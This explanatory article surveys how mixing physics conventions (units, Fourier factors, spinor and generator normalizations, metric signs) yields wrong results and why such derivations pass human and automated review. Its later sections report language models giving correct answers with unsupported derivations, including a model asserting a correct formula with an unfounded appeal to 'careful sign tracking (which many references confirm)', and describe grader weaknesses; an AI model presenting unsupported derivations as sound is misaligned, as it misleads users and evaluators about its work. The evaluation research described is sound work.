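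The unit of frequency is a separate choice. *Engineering dissipation with resistive elements in circuit quantum electrodynamics* writes its density as a function of the angular frequency ω, but 2kTR gives the correct voltage only if the integral is over dω/2π. The density is therefore per hertz even though its argument is in radians per second. Integrating over dω alone makes the mean square too large by a factor of 2π, again a pure number, and raises the rms voltage from 0.41 µV to 1.02 µV. Beckey and colleagues define their densities with an explicit 2π in front of a delta function, so a careful reader can infer that the integral is over dω/2π.

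Doubling the positive half of a quantum noise spectrum can itself be an error. *Introduction to Quantum Noise, Measurement and Amplification* (2008) points out that a classical noise spectrum is symmetric in frequency, whereas the two halves of a quantum spectrum describe different processes. The noise source absorbs energy at positive frequencies and emits it at negative ones. A resistor at absolute zero can absorb energy but cannot emit it, so its two-sided density is 2ħωR at positive frequencies and zero at negative ones. The one-sided density is the sum of the two halves, 2ħωR. Doubling the positive half, as one can for a warm resistor at low frequency, would give 4ħωR.

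### Momentum states and spinors

A quantum state with a definite momentum extends through all of space, so it cannot be normalized to a total probability of 1. In *Introduction to Renormalisation*, Melo (2019) sums over all such states with ∫ d³p/(2π)³, which implies that two of them overlap by (2π)³δ³(**p**−**q**). Hartle and Maybee multiply this overlap by 2E, where E is the energy, to make it the same for observers in relative motion. Their states are therefore larger than Melo's by a factor of √(2E).

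Beckey and colleagues omit both the 2E and the (2π)³, and put the compensating factor 1/√(2(2π)³ω) in their formula for the electromagnetic field. If a derivation sums over their states with Melo's d³p/(2π)³, each sum is too small by a dimensionless factor of (2π)³, about 248.

The factor of 2E, by contrast, has units. An amplitude in the relativistic convention contains a factor of √(2E) for each particle that enters or leaves, and the formula for a decay rate divides by 2E for each one to compensate. Suppose a particle of mass M at rest decays into two massless particles, each with energy M/2. If a writer computes the amplitude with Melo's states and puts it into the relativistic rate formula, the rate is too small by a factor of 2M × M × M = 2M³.

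For the Higgs boson, with a mass of 125 GeV, that factor is 3.9 million if the writer works in GeV and 3.9 × 10¹⁵ in MeV. A correct conversion between two descriptions of the same decay cannot depend on the unit of energy. But theorists often set M to 1 to simplify a calculation, which reduces the error to a harmless-looking factor of 2.

The normalization of spinors, the four-component objects that describe electrons and other spin-½ particles, is similarly ambiguous. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the incompatible choices in the particle physics literature. Some authors require ūu = 2m for a particle of mass m and others ūu = 1, where ū is the conjugate of the spinor u. A spinor in the first convention is √(2m) times the same spinor in the second.

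Their paper, which describes tools for language-model agents, uses the decay of a spinless particle into a fermion and its antiparticle as an illustration. In the convention with ūu = 2m, the sum of the squared amplitude over spins is 2y²(M² − 4m²), where y is the coupling, M the mass of the decaying particle and m that of each fermion. With ūu = 1, the sum is smaller by a factor of 4m², and the rate formula must contain m/E for each fermion instead of 1/(2E). A writer who changes the spinors but keeps 1/(2E) therefore gets a rate that is too small by a factor of 4m², which has units of energy squared.

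For a Higgs boson decaying into two tau particles, the rate in GeV is 12.6 times too small. For a decay into an electron and a positron, 4m² is about a millionth of a GeV², so the same mistake makes the rate almost a million times too large. As m approaches zero, the wrong rate becomes infinite while the correct one approaches y²M/(8π), so taking the massless limit is a quick way to find this mix of conventions. Authors who work with very light fermions tend to avoid ūu = 1 because a massless particle cannot satisfy it.

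### Generators and the colour factor

The theory of the strong force uses eight generators, which are 3×3 matrices for the symmetry group SU(3). Menzo and colleagues also list the normalization of these matrices among the conflicting conventions, since the trace of each matrix's square can be set to either ½ or 1.

The normalization of the SU(3) generators determines the colour factor C_F, which multiplies the force between a quark and an antiquark. The squares of the eight generators add up to C_F times the identity matrix, which has trace 3. If each square has trace ½, the traces add up to 4, so C_F = 4/3. If each square has trace 1, they add up to 8, so C_F = 8/3.

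At short distances, the potential energy of a quark and an antiquark whose colours cancel is −C_F α_s/r, where α_s = g²/(4π) and g is the strong coupling. Multiplying the generators by √2 requires dividing g by √2, because only their product appears in the theory. This doubles C_F and halves α_s, so the potential stays the same.

Combining C_F = 8/3 with the usual value of α_s makes the potential too large by a dimensionless factor of 2. If this potential alone binds the pair, as is approximately true for very heavy quarks, the binding energy is proportional to the square of the potential's strength and comes out four times too large.

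Comparing colour factors with each other reveals mixed conventions only if the factors themselves come from different conventions. The factor for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, is 3 in one convention and 6 in the other, but the ratio of the gluon factor to the quark factor is 9/4 in both.

### The constant between MS and modified MS

Calculations in quantum field theory include loops, in which a particle appears and disappears within a process and the calculation integrates over its momentum. Many of these integrals are infinite. A common remedy is to evaluate them in d = 4 − 2ε dimensions, where they are finite, subtract the part that diverges as ε goes to zero, and absorb it into the definition of the coupling. A typical integral, ∫ d^dk/(2π)^d × 1/(k² + Δ)², where Δ contains the squared masses and momenta, becomes

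(1/16π²) [1/ε − γ + ln 4π + ln(μ²/Δ)]

plus terms that vanish with ε. Here γ = 0.577 is Euler's constant, and μ is an arbitrary energy that keeps the units consistent. The 4π combines the factor 1/(2π)^d from the Fourier convention with the area of a sphere in d dimensions.

The minimal subtraction scheme (MS) removes only 1/ε. The modified scheme, usually written with a bar over the letters, removes 1/ε − γ + ln 4π. The finite remainders differ by a pure number, ln 4π − γ ≈ 1.95.

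This constant appears alongside ln μ², so changing scheme is equivalent to multiplying μ by e^{0.977}, or 2.66. This also changes the coupling because, as Melo stresses, even dimensionless couplings depend on the energy scale. At 91 GeV, the mass of the Z boson, α_s is about 0.118 in the modified scheme. To leading order in the coupling's energy dependence, the MS value at the same μ is about 0.103.

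A formula's coefficients must change when the definition of the coupling changes. The rate at which electrons and positrons annihilate through a photon into strongly interacting particles contains the factor 1 + α_s/π + c(α_s/π)². With five types of quark, c is 1.41 in the modified scheme and about 5.15 in MS. When each coefficient is used with the coupling from its own scheme, the factor is 1.0396 in the modified scheme and 1.0385 in MS. Combining the MS coefficient with the modified coupling gives 1.0448, which overstates the strong-force correction by about 13 per cent.

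The two consistent answers differ by 0.001 because the series stops at the second term. An observable would be identical in both schemes only if the calculation included every term, so this difference is not evidence of a mixed derivation. The mixed result differs by about five times as much, but recognizing that as an error requires an estimate of the omitted terms' size.

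## Electromagnetic units and constants set to one

The size of the strong coupling g depends on how an author normalizes the generators. The electron's charge e similarly depends on the system of electromagnetic units, which can change the units of e as well as its size.

### Three sets of equations

Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r as kq₁q₂/r². Measuring the force and the distance fixes the product kq₁q₂, but not k and the charges separately. *Babel of Units* (Carron, 2015), a history of electromagnetic units, traces the variety of unit systems to this freedom to choose k and to a similar freedom in defining the magnetic field. Gaussian, Heaviside–Lorentz and SI units each use a different k.

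A factor of 4π has to appear in either Coulomb's law or Gauss's law, because a sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr². SI and Heaviside–Lorentz units have it in Coulomb's law, while Gaussian units have it in Gauss's law, the Maxwell equation that relates the electric field **E** to the charge density ρ. The fine-structure constant α, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, is a pure number close to 1/137 in every system, but its formula in terms of e depends on the system.

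| | SI | Gaussian | Heaviside–Lorentz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb's law | q₁q₂/(4πε₀r²) | q₁q₂/r² | q₁q₂/(4πr²) |
| Gauss's law | ∇·**E** = ρ/ε₀ | ∇·**E** = 4πρ | ∇·**E** = ρ |
| Force on a moving charge | q(**E** + **v**×**B**) | q(**E** + **v**×**B**/c) | q(**E** + **v**×**B**/c) |
| Fine-structure constant α | e²/(4πε₀ħc) | e²/(ħc) | e²/(4πħc) |
| Electron charge | 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ C | 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.703 × 10⁻⁹ |
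| Charge, from the SI charge q | q | q/√(4πε₀) | q/√ε₀ |
| Electric field, from the SI field E | E | √(4πε₀) E | √ε₀ E |
| Magnetic field, from the SI field B | B | √(4π/μ₀) B | B/√μ₀ |

The last three rows give the translation rules, with μ₀ = 1/(ε₀c²). To convert a Gaussian formula to SI, a writer replaces each Gaussian charge with q/√(4πε₀) and each Gaussian electric field with √(4πε₀)E. The two factors cancel in the product qE, so the force stays the same. Converting a charge from Gaussian to Heaviside–Lorentz units without also converting the field makes the force too large by a factor of √(4π), about 3.54.

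A textbook's name doesn't always identify its unit system. Jackson (1975), in *Classical Electrodynamics*, a standard graduate text, uses Gaussian units throughout, but the third edition uses SI in its first ten chapters and Gaussian units in the remaining six, according to Carron's list of textbooks. In *si gaussian conversion*, a set of instructions for AI agents, zhiping0913 describes a companion file on electrodynamics as using SI "following Jackson, Griffiths" and another file as using Gaussian units. Agents that use both files must convert between the systems. An agent that took "following Jackson" literally could also copy a Gaussian formula from chapter 11 of the third edition into an SI derivation.

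Even the word "Gaussian" is ambiguous. Carron describes a variant that some plasma physicists also call Gaussian, in which the unit of current is larger by a factor of c, or 3 × 10¹⁰ in centimetres and seconds. The current term in Ampère's law, which gives the magnetic field of a current, is then 4π**j** instead of 4π**j**/c. Combining one version's law with the other's currents makes the magnetic field wrong by the same factor. Setting c to 1 makes the two versions identical, so natural units prevent this error.

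### Why metres and feet are different

Switching from SI to Gaussian units redefines charge, whereas switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by 3.28 but leaves distance equal to speed times time. SI treats electric current as an independent kind of quantity and defines charge as current multiplied by time. Gaussian units define charge through the force it exerts, so its unit is a length times the square root of a force. *SI and CGS Units in Electromagnetism* explains that the two kinds of charge have different physical meanings and should probably have different names.

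The conversion factor between the two charges therefore has units, unlike the 3.28 between metres and feet. For this reason, Carron recommends "corresponds to" instead of "equals" in electromagnetic conversions. His example is the abampere, an older unit of current defined as the square root of a dyne, a unit of force. One abampere corresponds to 10 amperes. Treating both statements as equations gives 1 ampere = 0.1 √dyne, which is false because no combination of mechanical units equals an ampere in SI.

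The same mistake can produce a wrong number with the right units. The oersted, the Gaussian unit of the magnetic field strength H, equals one abampere per centimetre and corresponds to 1000/(4π) amperes per metre. Converting amperes to abamperes and metres to centimetres in the SI value gives 1/(4π) abampere per centimetre, which is too small by a factor of 4π. Carron found this wrong value in a published handbook of physics and says it misled him for a long time. He recommends calculating a force or an energy for the same set-up in both systems. For example, two electrons one centimetre apart repel each other with a force of 2.31 × 10⁻¹⁹ dynes, whichever system is used.

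A popular shortcut for converting SI equations to Gaussian units is to replace 4πε₀ with 1. It works for Coulomb's law and for α, but Carron calls it dangerous because it fails for fields inside matter. The displacement field **D** used there is ε₀**E** + **P** in SI, where **P** describes how the material's charges shift. The shortcut turns this into **E**/(4π) + **P**, but the Gaussian definition is **E** + 4π**P**. Using the shortcut's version in the Gaussian law ∇·**D** = 4πρ gives an electric field 4π times too large, even in empty space. *SI Gaussian unit conversion*, a table of substitutions, includes a similar warning about permittivity, susceptibility and magnetic moments.

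### A cross-section 158 times too small

Particle physicists usually set ħ and c to 1, which makes e a pure number. In Heaviside–Lorentz units α = e²/(4π), so e = √(4πα) = 0.303. In Gaussian units α = e², so e = 0.085. Both values represent the same physical charge, and physicists who use either system commonly say only that they use natural units.

The Thomson cross-section σ is the effective area that an electron presents to low-energy light. It equals (8π/3)r_e², where r_e is the distance at which the electrostatic energy of two electrons would equal the rest energy of one. In Heaviside–Lorentz units with ħ = c = 1, r_e = e²/(4πm), where m is the electron's mass, so

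σ = (8π/3) × e⁴/(16π²m²) = e⁴/(6πm²).

In Heaviside-Lorentz units with ħ = c = 1, the Thomson cross section is e⁴/(6πm²). Substituting e² = 4πα gives 8πα²/(3m²), or 6.65 × 10⁻²⁵ cm² for an electron. Substituting the Gaussian relation e² = α instead gives α²/(6πm²), or 4.2 × 10⁻²⁷ cm². The formula and the relation are each correct in their own system, but combining them makes the result too small by a factor of 16π², about 158. The opposite mistake, putting the Heaviside-Lorentz value e = 0.303 into the Gaussian formula 8πe⁴/(3m²), makes the result too large by the same factor.

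Astronomers use this cross-section to calculate how bright a star can be before the pressure of its light drives off ionized hydrogen. For a star of the Sun's mass, the limit is about 33,000 times the Sun's brightness. The limit is inversely proportional to σ, so the mixed derivation gives about 5 million.

Each factor of e² contributes a factor of 4π to the error. The leading quantum correction to the electron's magnetic moment is e²/(8π²) in Heaviside–Lorentz units, or 0.00116. Substituting e² = α makes it 12.6 times too small. As with the colour factors, the error cancels in a ratio of two quantities with the same power of e, such as the Thomson cross-sections of an electron and a proton.

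### What ε₀ would have revealed

In SI, with every constant written out, the same cross-section is

σ = e⁴/(6πε₀²m²c⁴).

Substituting the Gaussian relation e² = αħc gives α²ħ²/(6πε₀²m²c²). Since ħ/(mc) is a length and α is a pure number, the result has units of area divided by ε₀². A cross-section must have units of area, so checking the units shows that the conventions are mixed. The correct SI relation, e² = 4πε₀αħc, cancels both factors of ε₀.

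Restoring only ħ and c doesn't provide this protection. Gaussian and Heaviside–Lorentz charges both have units of √(energy × length), so either version of e² gives an area. Setting ħ and c to 1 then removes the remaining units from e, and the same symbol can mean 0.303 (Heaviside–Lorentz) or 0.085 (Gaussian).

A misprint in Carron's chapter on SI shows the benefit of keeping ε₀. It gives the capacitance of two parallel plates as ε_rA/d, where A is the area of each plate, d is their separation and ε_r is a pure number describing the material between them. This expression is a length, but the SI unit of capacitance is the farad, so a reader can tell that ε₀ is missing. In Gaussian units capacitance is a length, so the same expression would pass a check of units even though the correct formula is ε_rA/(4πd).

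Keeping ε₀ in the equations protects only against errors that drop or add it. For example, e² = ε₀αħc has the right units but is missing a factor of 4π, and dimensional analysis can't detect missing numerical factors.

"Natural units" can also mean setting different constants to 1. Atomic physicists often set e, ħ, the electron's mass and 4πε₀ to 1. α then equals 1/c, so the speed of light is about 137. In these units, the leading relativistic corrections to hydrogen's energy levels contain a factor of 1/c², about 1/18,800. A writer who copies such a correction into a particle physics derivation and sets c to 1 makes it 18,800 times too large, comparable to the energy it corrects.

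### Magnetic susceptibility

Some quantities have no units in either the SI or Gaussian system but have different values in the two. A material's volume magnetic susceptibility χ is the ratio of its magnetization **M**, the magnetic moment per unit volume, to the field **H**. Within each system, **M** and **H** have the same units, so χ is a pure number.

The value of the magnetic susceptibility χ depends on the unit system because the coefficient of **M** does. Jackson explains that this coefficient is 1 in systems that put the 4π in Coulomb's law, such as SI and Heaviside–Lorentz, and 4π in systems that don't, such as Gaussian. In SI, **B** = μ₀(**H** + **M**), so the material multiplies the magnetic field by a factor of 1 + χ. In Gaussian units, **B** = **H** + 4π**M**, so the factor is 1 + 4πχ. An experimenter measures the same factor in either system, so the SI value of χ must be 4π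 times the Gaussian one. For water, χ is about −9.0 × 10⁻⁶ in SI and −7.2 × 10⁻⁷ in Gaussian units.

The minus sign means that a magnet repels water, and a strong enough magnet can levitate it. In SI, the product of the field and its vertical gradient has to reach μ₀dg/|χ|, where d is the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. The SI susceptibility gives about 1,370 T²/m, which powerful laboratory magnets can produce. Using the Gaussian susceptibility in the same formula gives about 17,100 T²/m, so a writer might conclude that those magnets are far too weak.

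A superconductor that completely expels a magnetic field has a magnetic susceptibility χ of −1 in SI units and −1/(4π), or about −0.080, in Gaussian units. Someone who mistook −0.080 for an SI value could conclude that only 8 per cent of the sample was superconducting.

Dividing χ by density gives the mass susceptibility, which has units, but those units don't show the factor of 4π between Gaussian and SI values. Converting cubic centimetres per gram to cubic metres per kilogram requires a factor of 10⁻³, but converting a Gaussian mass susceptibility to SI requires 4π × 10⁻³, because the two systems define χ differently.

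### Two Planck masses

The Planck mass is the combination of Newton's constant G, ħ and c that has units of mass. It equals √(ħc/G), or 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV/c². The reduced Planck mass replaces G with 8πG, the combination that appears in Einstein's equation, and equals 2.44 × 10¹⁸ GeV/c². The two differ by a factor of √(8π), about 5.0. Many authors drop the word "reduced". Jenkins, for example, defines "the Planck mass" as 1/√(8πG), with ħ and c set to 1.

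The square of the early universe's expansion rate is its energy density divided by 3M², where M is the reduced Planck mass. For an energy density of (10¹⁶ GeV)⁴, the rate is 2.4 × 10¹³ GeV. Substituting the ordinary Planck mass for M gives 4.7 × 10¹² GeV, about five times too small. The error is larger in formulas with higher powers of M. Newton's force between two particles contains 1/M², so the same substitution makes it 8π, or about 25, times too small. The probability that two particles scatter through that force contains 1/M⁴, so it comes out 632 times too small.

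Restoring ħ and c wouldn't expose the mistake, because both quantities are masses. Replacing M with its definition in terms of G would expose it, since G has only one standard meaning.

Setting the Planck mass to 1 removes its symbol from the equations, leaving the reader no symbol to look up. Jenkins does this in one chapter, which makes G equal to 1/(8π). Many texts on gravity instead set G to 1, which puts the horizon of a black hole of mass m at radius 2m. In Jenkins's units the radius is m/(4π), so using 2m in a derivation that follows Jenkins makes the horizon about 25 times too large.

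## Why a mixed derivation passes review

A reviewer who reads a derivation one line at a time can accept either 2m or m/(4π) as the radius of a black hole's horizon, because each formula is true in some convention. But the derivation is correct only if all its lines are true in the same convention, and checking each line separately doesn't test that.

### Three correct lines that contradict each other

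De Sitter space, the expanding universe that contains only vacuum energy, provides a short example. Suppose a derivation includes these lines:

- A free particle obeys p² = m².
- Einstein's equation is G_μν = 8πG T_μν.
- The scalar curvature of de Sitter space is R = 12H².

Each line is correct in some standard set of conventions. However, p² = m² requires a mostly minus metric, and the plus sign in front of 8πG means the Einstein sign is positive. With those two choices, R is −12H².

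The contradiction reverses the sign of the result. In the mostly minus signature, a vacuum with energy density ρ has T_μν = ρg_μν. Contracting Einstein's equation with g^μν gives −R = 32πGρ, and substituting R = 12H² gives ρ = −3H²/(8πG). The correct density is 3H²/(8πG).

Comparing the lines in pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because each pair is compatible. *GRQFT conventions* uses a mostly minus metric with a positive Einstein sign. Rindler's textbook uses a mostly minus metric with R = 12H², but its Einstein sign is negative. *Gravitation* uses a positive Einstein sign with R = 12H², but its metric is mostly plus. Reversing the sign in any one of the three lines makes the derivation consistent, so no single line contains the error.

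A derivation is locally valid if each line is true under some convention. It is jointly valid if all the lines are true under a single convention. Joint validity implies local validity, but not the other way round. A derivation that announces a change of convention and translates correctly is still jointly valid, since a reader can rewrite all its lines in one convention.

### What the usual checks can detect

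Physicists also test a finished result without rereading every line. Dimensional analysis can detect a missing ε₀, and it can detect the factor of 4m² from mismatched spinors if m is still a symbol. It can't detect a wrong sign or a missing 2π or 4π.

Another common test is to take a limit in which the answer is already known. This won't reveal a wrong factor if the limit is zero, since zero times any factor is still zero. It also won't reveal a factor that multiplies both sides of the comparison. For example, Newton's theory, applied to light as a stream of fast particles, predicts half the deflection that general relativity does. A writer who used the same mismatched inverse Fourier transform in both calculations would get both deflections 15.7 times too large, but their ratio would still be 2.

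Symmetry tests can't detect an overall factor either. A Coulomb potential that is 15.7 times too large is still the same in every direction. Symmetry tests can detect a wrong sign on one term of an equation if the symmetry depends on how the terms combine. In de Sitter space, giving R the wrong sign breaks the conformal symmetry of a massless field with ξ = 1/6.

Tests of positivity and stability are better at finding wrong signs. The three lines above give a negative energy density, and the wave equation with the wrong box operator gives waves that grow without limit. But some instabilities are real, as in the theory of the Higgs field, so a growing solution is a reason to check the signs rather than proof of a mistake.

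Comparing the result with a known value can reveal any wrong factor if the reviewer knows which convention the value uses. Suppose a writer calculates the SI susceptibility of water, omits a factor of 4π and gets −7.2 × 10⁻⁷. A handbook that lists Gaussian values gives the same number, so the wrong result looks correct.

| Mix | Units | Limiting case | Symmetry | Positivity, stability or causality | Known value |
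|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly minus wave equation with mostly plus □ | no | only at low momentum | no | yes, waves grow | yes, the particle's rest energy |
| Wave equation in de Sitter space with the wrong sign of R | no | no, the term vanishes as H goes to zero | yes, for conformal coupling | yes, the field grows | no measurement exists |
| Fourier transform and inverse with mismatched prefactors | no | no, the Coulomb potential vanishes at large r either way | no | no | yes, Gauss's law gives the wrong charge |
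| Plus sign in the exponents of both transforms | no | no, the response vanishes at late times either way | no | yes, the response precedes the kick | yes, the measured response |
| Two-sided thermal noise density over positive frequencies only | no | no, the noise vanishes at zero temperature either way | no | no | yes, the measured voltage |
| Spinors with ūu = 1 in the rate formula for ūu = 2m | yes, if m is a symbol | yes, the rate is infinite as m goes to zero | no | no | yes, the measured decay rate |
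| Heaviside–Lorentz cross-section with Gaussian e² = α | only if ε₀ is written | no, the cross-section vanishes for large m either way | no | no | yes, 6.65 × 10⁻²⁵ cm² for an electron |

A reviewer can catch the errors in the mismatched prefactors, the noise density and the cross-section in natural units only by comparing the result with a known value, which may not exist for a new calculation.

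### Errors that cancel

Checking the final result reveals only the combined effect of the errors. Reversing an overall sign twice restores it, so a correct final sign shows only that the number of reversals was even. Errors in numerical factors cancel less easily, but they can, as when a writer omits (2π)^{3/2} from the convolution theorem and then uses a mismatched inverse transform.

Even when the last line of a mixed derivation is right, the intermediate lines are still wrong, and anyone who reuses them gets a wrong result. *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model* (2026) describes using a language model to solve certain many-particle quantum models exactly. It reports that some of the language model's intermediate formulas had mistakes, although the final formulas were correct.

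Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, measured how often language models give correct answers with derivations that don't support them. They gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory and had Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, judge the derivation behind each correct answer. Its instructions listed several ways to fail, including a sign or factor error that a later step compensates for and a sign changed without justification to match a known result. On average, 7.2 per cent of the correct answers had derivations that failed. For the Llama models, from Meta, the rate was roughly 20 to 40 per cent.

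In one example, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had to find the central charge c, a number that characterizes a two-dimensional quantum field theory, as a function of a parameter λ. It wrote an expression that simplifies to c = 2 for every λ. On the next line, it wrote the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, and attributed it to "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". A grader that checked only the final formula would have given the answer full marks.

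Liu and colleagues don't separate mixed conventions from other causes, so their 7.2 per cent is not a rate of convention errors. The figure also covers only derivations with correct answers, which leaves out mixed derivations that ended in wrong ones.

### How automated graders judge derivations

Some older graders compared the wording of a derivation with that of a reference. *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions* (Meadows, James and Freitas, 2024) shows a derivation in which GPT-4 gets an integral wrong by a factor of 2π. The derivation still scored 81 out of 100 on ROUGE, a standard measure of text overlap, because most of its symbols matched the reference.

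Newer graders usually test whether the final answer is equivalent to the reference. Liu and colleagues check this with the computer algebra system SymPy and, if that is inconclusive, with Claude Opus 5. By this measure, twelve of the 39 models answered more than 95 per cent of the problems correctly. Claude's instructions are not to count the sign of iε as an error. That sign depends on the metric signature, so an answer whose only mistake is an iε from the wrong signature would pass.

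Judging a derivation is harder than judging its answer. When three experts in quantum field theory checked 60 of the responses, Claude Opus 5 agreed with them on 98 per cent of the final answers but only 73 per cent of the derivations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the figures were 92 and 67 per cent. The judge disagreed with the experts on more than a quarter of the derivations but found only 7.2 per cent unsupported across all the models, so the true rate of unsupported derivations could be considerably higher or lower.

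In one set of instructions from *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026), a judge without a reference solution gives a score from 1 to 5 based on physical laws, logical consistency, formulas, symbols, units and plausibility. A mixed derivation can satisfy almost all of these criteria, because its formulas are genuine and its units are often right. Only the logical consistency criterion clearly applies to mixed conventions. A judge who noticed a missing 2π might still give a 4, which allows "minor algebra/unit issues".

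A reference solution helps, but it has its own convention. The verifier in *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), a method for training small models, looks for the first step where a solution departs from the reference. If the reference uses a mostly-minus metric signature and the solution uses mostly-plus throughout, that step could be correct. To avoid flagging it as an error, the verifier has to translate between the signatures.

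*PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checks intermediate results as well as final answers. It turns 100 papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks, each with a list of checkpoints. GPT-5 scored the responses of six models, and the best got 44.27 out of 100. Checkpoints can expose an intermediate error that later cancels, but only if one of them covers the affected line.

These studies also sort errors in ways that make mixed conventions hard to count. Zhang and colleagues use four categories: wrong concepts or formulas, faulty derivations, calculation errors and incomplete answers. A formula from the wrong signature could fall into any of the first three. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) automatically relabels "sign error" as "mathematical", which groups sign errors caused by mixed conventions with ordinary algebra mistakes. *CMPhysBench*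 (2025), a benchmark for condensed matter physics, comes closer to identifying mixed conventions, with separate categories for inconsistent notation and unit errors.

Liu and colleagues have a category for answers in which a familiar textbook result replaces what the problem specified, including its metric or normalization. But they categorize only responses with wrong final answers, so they never categorize a mixed derivation whose errors cancel.

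No study appears to have measured how often a judge detects an unannounced change of convention in a physics derivation. Using several judges, as *PhysElite* (2026) does for Olympiad-level problems, may not help, because different models can reach the same wrong result.

Research on checking mathematical proofs offers some indirect evidence. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. The method was tested on 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected, and it found more of the errors than a model that judged each paper as a whole.

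This method would be reliable for the three lines about de Sitter space only if each module listed its metric signature and Einstein sign among its premises. Otherwise, every module could pass even if the lines used different conventions.

Tests of step-by-step checking also tend to assume that an error occurs at a particular step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), another mathematics benchmark that Barkallah and colleagues use, labels each step of a proof as right or wrong, and one of its tasks is to find the first wrong step. In the de Sitter example, which line first conflicts with earlier ones depends on the order of the lines.

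### Correct derivations that reviewers reject

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct derivation because its conventions look inconsistent. For example, a reviewer might compare Bai and Huang's collision formulas with a textbook, miss the explanation of their "hybrid convention", and report several sign errors. Hartle's announced changes in the treatment of ħ could mislead a reviewer in a similar way.

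Automated graders often reject correct answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 250 benchmark questions, drawn from four benchmarks, for which graders had rejected the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The physicists attributed 143 rejections to flawed questions or reference solutions, 95 to graders rejecting correct answers, and only 12 to the model.

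Many of the 95 grading errors had nothing to do with conventions. In one, the grader did not recognize that P/(3√6) and √6P/18 are equal. Another error concerned the force between the ends of a polymer chain, where the model included a minus sign to show attraction and the reference gave only the magnitude. The model's formula also contained a factor that tends to 1 in the limit the question specified. The reviewer noted that the sign of the force law was a matter of convention.

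Conventions also caused some flaws in the questions themselves. One problem involved calculating the energy of a magnetic model, but didn't specify whether the model's formula used Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Since each term multiplies two of them, the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. A grader with only one of these values would reject a correct calculation based on the other reading.

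People find these judgements difficult too. Two reviewers independently examined 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed about the source of the error in 56 of them (29 per cent). A third review settled each disagreement.

A stricter checker catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues make theirs stricter by running it several times and accepting a proof only if every run accepts it. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a correct change of convention, and the runs were independent, at least one of eight runs would flag it 57 per cent of the time.

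Planting errors in published papers is one way to measure both kinds of mistake. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, because a checker can find a randomly flipped sign by algebra alone. He also warns that automatic scoring can't reliably tell a false alarm from a real error that was already in the paper.

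The wording of the task also matters. Abram points out that asking a system to find the error in a paper tells it that an error exists, whereas asking it to review the paper requires it to decide whether to flag anything. He considers the review task far more realistic and far harder. A review test for mixed conventions would need some derivations with an unannounced switch and others that announce the switch and translate every formula correctly.

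## How language models come to mix conventions, and how often

A physicist who supervises a language model through a whole calculation can see mistakes that a test of final answers would miss. Matthew Schwartz, a quantum field theorist at Harvard, described one such calculation in March 2026. The first item on his list of things the model did badly is keeping to a set of conventions.

### A supervised calculation in quantum chromodynamics

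In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, produce a research paper in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. The paper concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The aim was to correct the prediction for its distribution at the Sudakov shoulder, a point where the usual approximations fail. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

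He gave Claude only text instructions. He didn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he allowed himself to paste in work by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The plan had 102 tasks in seven stages, and for each task Claude wrote a file it could consult later. The project took 110 drafts and 36 million tokens.

Schwartz found that when the conventions were non-standard, Claude constantly went back to textbook defaults, even when he made it write the conventions down and told it to stick to them. Written notes should help, since a model can reread its earlier choices instead of keeping track of them through a long conversation, but formulas in the draft often didn't match Claude's own notes. Claude also struggled with simple factors of 2 when normalizing the output of a simulation.

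The account doesn't include a count of these lapses or an example of a sign that changed because of one. It is good evidence that a model can abandon a convention it has written down, but it provides little information about how often this happens.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. Agreement among all three was a good indication that a result was correct, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them seemed able to use the modified minimal subtraction scheme correctly, and they couldn't resolve a stray ln 4π.

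Schwartz doesn't say where the logarithm came from, but it is easy to produce one by mixing two versions of the scheme. A typical loop integral gives 1/ε − γ + ln 4π + ln(μ²/Δ), and there are two common ways to reduce this to ln(μ²/Δ):

- Subtract 1/ε − γ + ln 4π at the end.
- Replace μ² with μ²e^γ/(4π) at the start, which cancels −γ + ln 4π, then subtract only 1/ε.

Some authors define the integral without its factors of 4π, so their replacement is just μ²e^γ. A writer who combines that replacement with the usual integral and subtracts 1/ε gets ln(μ²/Δ) + ln 4π.

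The same mistake does more damage in a calculation like Schwartz's. Particles can radiate at low energy and almost parallel to their direction of motion, and integrals over such radiation typically start with 1/ε². An uncancelled factor of (4π)^ε turns this into

1/ε² + (ln 4π)/ε + ½(ln 4π)²

plus terms that vanish with ε. The last term shifts the finite part by 3.2. The middle term adds a divergence, and if only one piece of the calculation contains it, the divergences of the separate pieces no longer cancel.

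Checking whether the result depends on the arbitrary scale μ can expose such a mismatch. Claude didn't know which checks to make, so Schwartz had to take it through this and other standard checks in the field. Each revealed mistakes in the equations or the code.

The most serious error in the draft was in its central formula, which Claude had copied unchanged from a different physical system. No translation rule would have repaired the formula, so this wasn't a mixed convention. But the error would look much the same to a reader, because the formula was familiar and seemed natural. Schwartz missed the problem at first, then spent hours confirming it.

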